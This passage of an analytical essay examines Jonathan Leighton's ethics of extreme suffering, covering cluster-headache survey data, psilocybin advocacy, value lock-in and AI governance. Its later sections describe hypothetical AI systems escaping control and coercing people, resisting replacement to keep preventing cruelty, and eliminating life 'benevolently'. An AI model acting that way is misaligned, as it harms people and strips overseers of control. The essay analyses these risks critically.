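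The table does not represent the general population. OPIS recruited partly through patient support groups and Reddit, and 80 of the 485 respondents reported having had cluster headaches, when a random sample of that size would be expected to include about one. (Leighton suspects that some of the 80 had a different kind of headache.) Respondents' average life satisfaction was 4.8 out of 10, compared with 6.7 in the rich countries where most of them lived. They also gave durations only for what had hurt them most. Of the 101 who had experienced tinnitus, 88 didn't choose it, so the 119-day figure describes a badly affected minority. The loneliness figure is an average of nine people's answers, so an error of 90 days in one answer would change it by ten days.

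A 9 for tinnitus may not mean the same as a 9 for cluster headaches. OPIS defined 10 as the worst suffering imaginable, "literally unbearable", and people who have never been in agony may imagine something milder. The best check is to ask the same people about several conditions. Burish and colleagues did this with 1,604 cluster headache patients, who rated the pain of their attacks at 9.7 on average. Those who had also given birth rated labour at 7.2, and those who also had migraine rated it at 5.4. Leighton is considering adjustments of this kind for a larger survey, along with a plainer definition of 10 as the point where suffering overrides the will to go on living.

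Even so, the survey's respondents reported a good deal of extreme suffering that a count of physical pain would miss, from mainly psychological conditions, including some that one might expect to be milder. For depression, the remembered and current answers agree fairly well at the severe level. Respondents remembered spending 21% of the year at 7 or above, and 11 of 61 (18%) were at that level when they answered. The answers agree less well at the extreme level. Respondents remembered 25 days of the year at that level, but only one of the 61 was there when answering, which would be about six days a year.

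### Remembered and present suffering

The estimates differ more for cluster headaches. The 45 patients remembered spending an average of 2,687 hours (112 days) a year at 9 or 10. But only four of the 42 current patients rated their suffering that high while filling in the form. If that moment was typical, patients spend 4/42 of their time in extreme suffering, or about 35 days a year.

The remembered figure of 112 extreme days a year is almost certainly too high. Patients put 84% of their severe hours in the extreme range, which suggests that they marked whole stretches of a bad season as extreme when only the attacks were. Leighton calculates that three hours of severe attacks a day would add up to about 11 extreme days a year for a patient who has them for three months, and 45 for one who has them all year. Some 80 to 85% of patients have the first, episodic form and the rest have the chronic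 form, so the average is about 17 days. The calculation leaves out fear and trauma between attacks, but he concludes that the true number is probably several times lower than 112.

The figure of 35 days could be too high or too low. With only four people at the top of the scale, an ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about 14 to 81 days. Hardly anyone fills in a questionnaire during a severe attack, which lowers the figure. Only one of the 485 respondents rated their physical pain at 10 while answering, and that person didn't have cluster headaches. But patients in the middle of a bout are probably more likely to read a support group's page than patients who have been free of pain for a year, which raises the figure.

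### Parra's global estimate

Parra used the medical literature to study the same condition. He multiplied the number of patients by the frequency, length and intensity of their attacks, using simulated patients to represent variation. The number of patients is fairly well established. A 2008 meta-analysis found that 53 adults in 100,000 have cluster headaches in a given year, or about 3 million worldwide. *Prevalence, demographics, comorbidities, and treatment patterns*, a study of American health records, gives a five-year figure of 56.7 per 100,000 and cites 48.6 for Norway.

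The weak point of the estimate is its data on intensity, because the three studies Parra found in which patients recorded attacks in a diary differ widely. Torelli and Manzoni's 42 patients each described one typical untreated attack, and 69% of these reached 9 or more. Russell's 24 patients rated 77 untreated attacks on a five-point scale and gave 30% of them the top rating. In the largest study, by Snoer and colleagues, 57 patients recorded 500 attacks, most of them treated, with a median intensity of about 7. Parra fitted curves to these data, added some weight for mild attacks that patients probably hadn't recorded, and assumed that each attack stays at its peak for 70% of its duration.

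Parra estimated 74,200 person-years of pain a year, of which 46,200 were at 7 or above and 13,600, or about 5 million days, were extreme pain at 9 or above. In a later journal article he changed some inputs, chiefly the share of severe attacks, and got 8,569 person-years, or 3.1 million days, with a range from 0.7 to 11 million depending on the assumptions. His assumption that 20% of patients have the chronic form may still be too high, since *Chronic Cluster Headache Is a Rare Disease* puts the share between 3.5 and 13.7%.

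Five million days divided among 3 million patients is less than two days each. The later estimate works out to about one day each, and even the top of Parra's range gives under four. If patients worldwide averaged the survey's 112 days, the total would be several hundred million days. No plausible adjustment to the model closes a gap that large, so the two methods must be measuring different people and different things.

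Selection explains part of the difference between the two figures. Support groups attract the worst affected patients, much as specialist clinics do. For example, in a Danish study by Petersen, Lund and colleagues (2022), *The economic and personal burden of cluster headache*, 37% of the 400 patients had the chronic form. Recall explains more, as Leighton's own calculation suggests. The rest comes from differences in method. Parra counted pain during attacks, many of which never reach 9, and allowed for treatment. OPIS asked about suffering in general, so patients could include dread of the next attack and distress from months of poor sleep. Parra's figure is the better guide to how much extreme pain the attacks cause. There is no good figure yet for suffering between attacks, and the survey gives researchers a reason to produce one.

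### Psilocybin and the campaign for access

The small total helps campaigners, because treating 3 million people is a manageable task. OPIS published a policy paper in 2020 calling for legal access to psilocybin for cluster headaches, and Leighton now sits on the advisory board of ClusterFree, a campaign that Parra leads. *Today we’re announcing a new cluster headache advocacy and research initiative* (2025) launched the campaign with a global open letter and letters to 11 countries, which ask governments to ease restrictions on psychedelics. ClusterFree also wants better access to ordinary treatments, mainly oxygen and triptans, a class of drugs that can stop an attack. Only 47% of patients in the EU had unrestricted access to these treatments in 2019. Parra both produces the main estimate of the problem and leads the campaign to solve it, but he has published his code and his ranges, so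 others can check the work.

The case for psilocybin began with cluster headache patients who treated themselves. Sewell, Halpern and Pope interviewed 53 patients who had used psilocybin or LSD. Of 26 who had taken psilocybin during attacks, 22 said it stopped them, and 25 of 48 said it had ended a whole bout. In an online survey of 270 other patients, 68% of those who had used psilocybin or related drugs rated the relief at 4 or 5 out of 5. Patients rated standard treatments lower, with 53% of triptan users, 54% of oxygen users and 5% of opioid users calling them very or completely effective.

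These numbers are impressive, but they come from people who chose to take the drug and report on it. Patients who got nothing from it have less reason to join a forum about it. Cluster headaches also stop by themselves, an attack usually within three hours and a bout usually within 12 weeks, so someone who takes psilocybin in week nine and is well by week eleven may credit the drug with a recovery that would have happened anyway. OPIS replies that some chronic patients, who have little or no natural relief, stopped having attacks after a few doses. That is the most persuasive part of the patient evidence, although we can't tell from a few striking recoveries how often the drug fails.

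There is little controlled evidence that psychedelics prevent attacks. At Yale, the neurologist Emmanuelle Schindler and colleagues compared psilocybin with a placebo in 14 patients. Attacks fell by about three a week in the psilocybin group and hardly changed in the placebo group, but with so few patients the difference could have been due to chance. *Hallmarks of primary headache* (2025), a review by Coppola and colleagues, notes that most evidence for complementary treatments comes from uncontrolled research on patients for whom standard drugs had not worked. ClusterFree's unqualified statement that psilocybin and LSD "can effectively prevent attacks" therefore claims more than the trials have shown.

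Better trials of psychedelics for cluster headache are on the way. The George Institute's *The "suicide headache" that's costing Australians their jobs* announces funding for PEACE, a trial of psilocybin as a preventive treatment. In the institute's survey of 202 Australian patients, only 6% called their current treatment very effective, and 66% were very interested in research on psilocybin. In the Netherlands, according to ClusterFree's *The most painful condition known to medicine demands urgent action*, two hospitals are recruiting chronic patients for a placebo-controlled trial of low-dose LSD. Researchers need to establish how much of the benefit goes beyond placebo and natural recovery, how long it lasts, which dose is enough and whether repeated use is safe. It will be hard to keep patients from guessing which group they are in, because the effects of a psychedelic are easy to recognize,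 though low doses may help.

OPIS argues that patients' pain gives them a right to try psychedelics now, even if doubts remain. One can accept this without accepting that the drugs work as well as patients say. Faraidoon Haghdoost of the George Institute points out that many patients already buy them from unregulated sources. Letting doctors prescribe a known dose would at least make that safer. The argument supports supervised access while trials continue, but it wouldn't justify telling patients that the question of how well the drugs work is settled.

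### Lives rated 5 out of 10

The survey also produced a result that seems awkward for Leighton. The 42 people with current cluster headaches rated their satisfaction with life at 5.5 on average, slightly above the 4.8 for all respondents. The 13 who said the condition was making them suffer at that moment averaged 4.8. A reader of the results asked whether such patients would trade places with someone in a poor country who rates life at 2 but has no cluster headaches and, if not, why money should go to the patients first.

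Part of the puzzle comes from the comparison, because the whole sample was unusually dissatisfied. A score of 5.5 is more than a point below the average for rich countries. The harm is also visible in answers to other questions. Petersen and colleagues found that even between bouts, episodic patients were nine times as likely as healthy people to call their health poor or very poor, and the review *Cluster headache* gives the figures as 9% and 1%. Surveys also leave out patients who have killed themselves, and 55% of patients in the Australian survey reported suicidal thoughts.

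Leighton replies that evaluating a life differs from undergoing its worst moments. A patient with supportive friends, an understanding community and months without pain can reasonably call her life middling even if she found her attacks unbearable. He would also reverse the trade and ask the person at 2 whether they would accept hours of excruciating attacks every day for two or three months a year in return for life in a rich country. He says that only someone who had known both conditions could answer meaningfully, and he doubts that many who had experienced cluster headaches would choose them.

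This fits his definition of extreme suffering, which depends on how things seem while it lasts, and it shows that a score of 5 is no evidence that the attacks are tolerable. Leighton is less convincing when he attributes much of the favourable score to bias, because his own measures also depend on self-reports. If he trusts a patient who says that an attack was a 10, he needs a good reason to distrust her when she says, on a quiet day, that her life is going fairly well. She may be right both times. If so, her attacks deserve urgent treatment, but her satisfaction with the rest of her life also matters, and the YLSS and DLES were not designed to record it.

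## Reasoning about AI and the long-term future

Because nobody can survey beings who don't exist yet, Leighton has to reason about the far future from scenarios, most of which involve artificial intelligence. In *New book*, his forum announcement of *The Tango of Ethics*, he wrote that only a future that "encodes and reflects" the prevention of extreme suffering is reasonable to try to preserve. He makes a similar point in a heading in the book's contents list, where he calls reducing existential risks "an intuition with conditions". Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

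Leighton doesn't conclude that people should stop trying to prevent catastrophes. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum shortly before the book came out, he pointed out that many catastrophes would cause widespread suffering and that no one wants to die in one. His condition would count against survival only if someone could tell in advance that the survivors would build a cruel world, which nobody can do. In practice, it is a reason to care about what kind of society survives.

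### Machines that might suffer

The book's chapter on the causes of intense suffering ends by discussing machines. In the interview with Sentientism, Leighton said that helping artificial beings might in some ways be less controversial than helping wild animals, because it wouldn't interfere with nature. His host added that people might be quite close to creating trillions of artificial beings that could perhaps suffer, which would make humanity an "evil creator", knowingly or not.

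Suffering on that scale would be an s-risk. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote a 2017 paper on superintelligence and suffering with Lukas Gloor, defined an s-risk on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* as a risk of severe suffering vastly exceeding all that has existed on Earth so far. Leighton worries that people who concentrate on s-risks will find smaller horrors acceptable. If a regime tortured a million people for a thousand years, that would fall well short of the definition, but each victim's agony would be just as urgent.

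The 2026 paper *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, by contrast, traces drives and feelings to biological evolution, finds no equivalent in large language models and concludes that AIs cannot suffer. This is a fair reason to distrust a chatbot's complaints, which may only echo human writing, but a weaker reason to rule out suffering in every possible machine. Engineers could give a robot an internal damage signal that it must act to stop, and no one could tell whether the signal hurts just from knowing that they designed it.

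Large numbers of AI systems can make machine suffering look like a pressing subject even if it is unlikely. With a trillion systems, a one-in-a-thousand chance that they can suffer gives an expected billion sufferers, while a one-in-a-trillion chance gives an expected one, and nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth.

### The dispute over value lock-in

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values controls the future and can hardly be changed. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues for avoiding it and reflecting on ethics for a long time, perhaps centuries. People who had locked in their values a century ago would have got many things wrong, and he expects the same of people today. He also fears that anyone who tried to lock in values through AGI might lose control of the AGI. If everyone knew that lock-in was ruled out, rivals would have less reason to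 race for it and compromise on safety.

Leighton replied in his forum post that the world may not have centuries, because a totalitarian government could use AI to entrench itself much sooner, and even a partial lock-in could be hard to escape. He believes people already know the core principles: intense suffering is terrible whoever experiences it, people have physical and emotional needs, and cooperation generally works better than confrontation. MacAskill lists which beings have moral status as an unresolved question. This puzzles Leighton, who thinks any being that can suffer deserves concern.

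The argument from time is stronger than it may look, because a 1% annual chance of a cruel lock-in would add up to about 95% over three centuries of reflection. But MacAskill wants to remove that risk before the long reflection begins, and Leighton's approach would face the same threat from dictators. An open attempt to lock in compassion would also give people with other values a reason to try to lock in theirs first.

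MacAskill and Leighton agree more about spreading values than about making them permanent. MacAskill favours promoting general principles such as the Golden Rule, which Leighton accepts if it covers all sentient beings and puts the most urgent needs first. People can teach the rule, legislate for it and train machines on it without making it permanent. Leighton's worry about time supports starting this work now, but it doesn't justify preventing later generations from revising the result.

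Before locking in a principle, we would want to know that it is right. Wide agreement is some evidence of that. Nearly every moral view includes the claim that agony is bad, but there is no such agreement that no amount of happiness can offset it. People can also misapply a principle that is right. Into the 1980s, some surgeons operated on newborns with little or no anaesthesia because they thought babies barely felt pain. Those surgeons could have sincerely endorsed a rule against causing agony. If someone had locked in that rule along with the surgeons' beliefs about babies, nobody could have corrected the mistake.

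Leighton could propose locking in the principle and leaving its application open, but that would leave much of his ethics unsettled: where extreme suffering begins, which creatures can experience it, and how small a risk of it must be to be worth taking. An AGI that refused any risk of agony could not approve a bus timetable, because buses sometimes crash. A ban on torture is safer to entrench, since it limits what governments may do without giving a powerful machine a quantity to minimise.

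### What an AGI might learn from human conduct

The book's last chapter has a section on "embedding xNU+ ethics into AGI". In the forum post, Leighton describes a less direct way for values to get there:

1. Developers design an AGI to align itself with human values.
2. The AGI infers those values from how people behave.
3. It observes that people tolerate agony on factory farms and in hospitals without morphine.
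4. It gives agony little weight, and then its values become locked in.

On Leighton's account, relieving pain today also improves the example a future AGI learns from. He doesn't call this the most likely scenario, but he thinks the effect might be "monumental".

Language models seem to absorb common attitudes. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave 17 models 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to eat, wear or hunt. On average, the models labelled 86% of the statements speciesist (discriminating by species) but only 34% morally wrong. They condemned using animals for fur more often than for meat (49% of cases compared with 28%), much as people in Western countries do. Newer models were not reliably more critical. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called 30% of the statements wrong, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, called 21% wrong.

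The models learned these attitudes mostly from text, including writing by animal advocates, and from companies' later training. The results therefore don't show that treating chickens better would produce kinder models.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to change a model's values directly. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on about 2,500 synthetic documents that resembled institutional reports. The documents presented concern for welfare as something that successful institutions practise and helpful AI assistants naturally develop, but contained no commands to care about animals. They trained a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then tested both copies on 26 questions about animal ethics, and another AI model graded the answers against up to 13 criteria.

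| Ordinary training added afterwards | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text, so the large early gap isn't a clean comparison. The gap later closed partly because the lessons faded and partly because the second copy gained ten points from further training that had nothing to do with animals. That gain suggests the test partly measures skill at answering questions.

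The grading is also open to doubt because the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote the documents and marked the answers. When other models wrote the documents, scores fell from about 47% to 37 or 38%. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini wrote better documents, but a grader might also prefer answers that resemble its own prose.

Their comparison with documents about urban density is more convincing. A model trained on documents about animal welfare scored 55.7%, while one trained on documents about urban density scored 44.8%. The first model also became more compassionate towards humans, whom its documents never mentioned, and this effect survived later training.

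If these results hold for larger models, anyone who wants an AGI to care about agony should talk to its developers, who choose the training texts and their order. The order may matter a good deal, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that Tice and colleagues, who started from a model without instruction training, found that similar effects lasted. Morphine for cancer patients is worth paying for because it relieves their pain, and its influence on a future AGI is too speculative to add much to the case.

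CaML, Brazilek and Tidmarsh's group, also has a more cautious aim than Leighton's. In *Our Research*, CaML says it wants powerful AI to accept that it may be wrong about ethics and so avoid locking in poor values. That would leave room for the kind of revision MacAskill wants.

### *Compassionate Governance*

Leighton told Sentientism that the strongest safeguard is compassionate government worldwide, because once a technology becomes possible, somebody will probably build it unless a global agreement prevents it. *Compassionate Governance*, the guide that OPIS launched in June 2025, explains how to achieve such government. In the guide's section on AI, OPIS argues for trying to keep humans in control, drawing on the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and on PauseAI, which campaigns to pause the development of the most powerful systems.

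Much of the guide is about democracy. OPIS recommends wider use of citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence on a single issue and propose what to do. It also wants countries to abandon first-past-the-post elections, where a candidate can win a seat with 34% of the vote if two rivals get 33% each. Its other recommendations cover open-source government, conflict resolution and policies to prevent suffering in people, animals and potentially machines.

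Leighton expects people to become more cooperative when governments listen to them and meet their needs. That is plausible for people, but animals and machines can't vote. A parliament that represents its voters more accurately will also represent their preference for cheap chicken, so electoral reform could fail to reduce the worst animal suffering. Citizens' assemblies are more promising because their members might look at evidence about cages that they never consider in a supermarket, though they could still decide that cheap food matters more.

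Domestic reform also does little about international arms races. In his earlier forum post, Leighton discussed a dilemma from the social philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger, in which many independent powers make catastrophe more likely but one central power can easily become a tyranny. Leighton wants cooperation strong enough to avoid both, and acknowledges that the problem may be extremely complicated.

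### Three routes to large-scale suffering

In July 2026, Leighton and David Veldran argued in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* that the underlying problem is values more than technology. They divide the risks into human misuse of AI, uncontrolled misaligned AI, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. Their table lists more than 20 scenarios in a few words each. The steps below illustrate how one scenario from each category could unfold.

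They list the optimisation of factory farming under human misuse. A poultry company tells an AI system to cut the cost per kilogram of meat. The system finds that adjusting air, light and medicine lets it crowd more birds into a shed before too many die. Prices fall, people buy more chicken and competitors copy the method. The AI has done what its owners asked, and they could stop it at any time.

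A misaligned AI might inflict suffering to make people comply. Suppose a system escapes its developers' control while pursuing as much computing power as possible. It still needs people to run power stations and repair machines, and threatening them costs less than paying them. Threats work only if people believe them, so the AI punishes some of those who refuse. It keeps humanity alive because people are useful to it, but in conditions that may be worse than extinction.

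The table's entry for AI aligned with flawed values includes optimising for measures that leave out suffering. For example, governments might hand their health budgets to an AI and tell it to avert as many DALYs as possible. DALYs give very little weight to pain relief for the dying, so the system would be following its instructions exactly if it spent the money for morphine on treatments that extend lives. By the time doctors objected that patients were screaming in pain, officials could no longer change the system's goal.

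Scenarios like these describe what could happen without estimating how likely it is. Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely, because every step has to occur. A scenario with five steps, each with an even chance once the previous one has happened, has about a 3% chance of occurring. There may be many other ways to reach the same outcome, so a low probability for one scenario doesn't mean the overall risk is low.

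Leighton and Veldran recommend putting the prevention of suffering first in AI governance and development, assessing how AI systems affect suffering, keeping AI under responsible human control, and basing international cooperation on compassionate values. OPIS's counts of severe and extreme suffering could help with the assessments, but only for people who can rate what they feel. Human control would prevent the second and third disasters, but preventing the first depends on that control being responsible, because the poultry company already has full control.

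Even people who share Leighton's priorities doubt how much they can influence AI. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* presents the possible scale of suffering as a reason to act despite uncertain odds, but also raises the question of whether a small group of altruists can steer a technology driven by economic and strategic pressures. It suggests research and building up the field, which could be useful in many futures. Leighton's work on government is broader still. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* notes that broad efforts can improve a wider range of futures, while targeted ones are less likely to backfire because they change fewer things at once.

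### Whether the danger was overlooked

Leighton and Veldran say that discussions of AI safety have overlooked scenarios in which uncontrolled AI has flawed values. Sotala and Gloor's 2017 paper partly supports this. They observed that earlier writers had mostly treated extinction by an indifferent AI as the worst case, and argued that civilisations may face worse fates. This brought suffering into the discussion, but suffering caused by an AI that shares ordinary human values is a narrower subject.

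Others have since written about how AI could affect the long-term future. Stewart, in *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*, describes an AI that takes over with the speciesist values common among humans and leaves wild animals to starve because it finds nature beautiful. *Intent alignment without moral alignment*, a forum essay, warns that an obedient AI could let its operators set the world's values indefinitely. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), published a month before Leighton and Veldran's paper, argues that human values, which evolved for short-term survival and tribal cohesion, are a poor target for AI. An essay from 80,000 Hours, *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, gives more weight to terrible acts by a surviving civilisation than to extinction.

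So researchers have noticed the category, but the claim is better supported for official policy, at least where animals are concerned. Stewart and Ronen Bar analysed intergovernmental frameworks for AI and found that they systematically exclude animals' interests. Serbia's 2023 guidelines are the only national ones Stewart knows of that mention animals' wellbeing, and he calls the reference vague and minimal.

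### Human control or a compassionate ruler

Before the book was published, Leighton wrote that an AGI that took over should resemble "the most compassionate benevolent dictator". It would try to eradicate extreme suffering without threatening people or unduly restricting their freedom. *Compassionate Governance* and the 2026 paper call for human control instead. These positions can be compatible if human control is the plan and the benevolent dictator is the fallback, since he described the dictator only for the case where control has already failed. He left open whether it could truly be benevolent.

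Obedience and an overriding concern for preventing agony are hard to combine in one machine. If a poultry company orders its AI to crowd the sheds, an obedient system complies. A system whose main goal is to prevent agony has a reason to refuse, and also to stop the company from replacing it with an obedient one. Developers could aim for a system that refuses to take part in cruelty but never resists shutdown, though the chickens might still suffer under its replacement. Leighton could accept that risk and still put preventing intense suffering first, because a machine that overrides people whenever it thinks suffering is at stake could cause far more suffering if it were wrong.

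Leighton and Veldran also list the "benevolent" elimination of sentient life as a risk (the quotation marks are theirs). Critics of negative utilitarianism say the theory recommends this, and a machine that put preventing extreme suffering above everything else might do it.

The table classifies such a machine as misaligned, which is true if its designers wanted people to live. But if they had built in only the detached side of xNU+, the machine would be working as designed and would belong under AI aligned with flawed values. The design has to include the "+", and the "+" has to be more than a way of avoiding frustration, or it would not restrain a machine that could end all life painlessly.

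Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, distinguishes views on which extinction is bad only if it happens in a bad way, views on which the loss of the future makes it worse, and views that favour it. Leighton does not think non-existence is bad, so he would have to object to how the machine causes extinction, which is by killing people who want to live and have not consented. Mogensen, in an interview that Qureshi and Wiblin published, also takes arguments for extinction seriously but concludes that people should remain committed to humanity's survival. For an AGI to share that commitment, its designers would have to forbid it to override people's wish to live, even when overriding it would hurt nobody.
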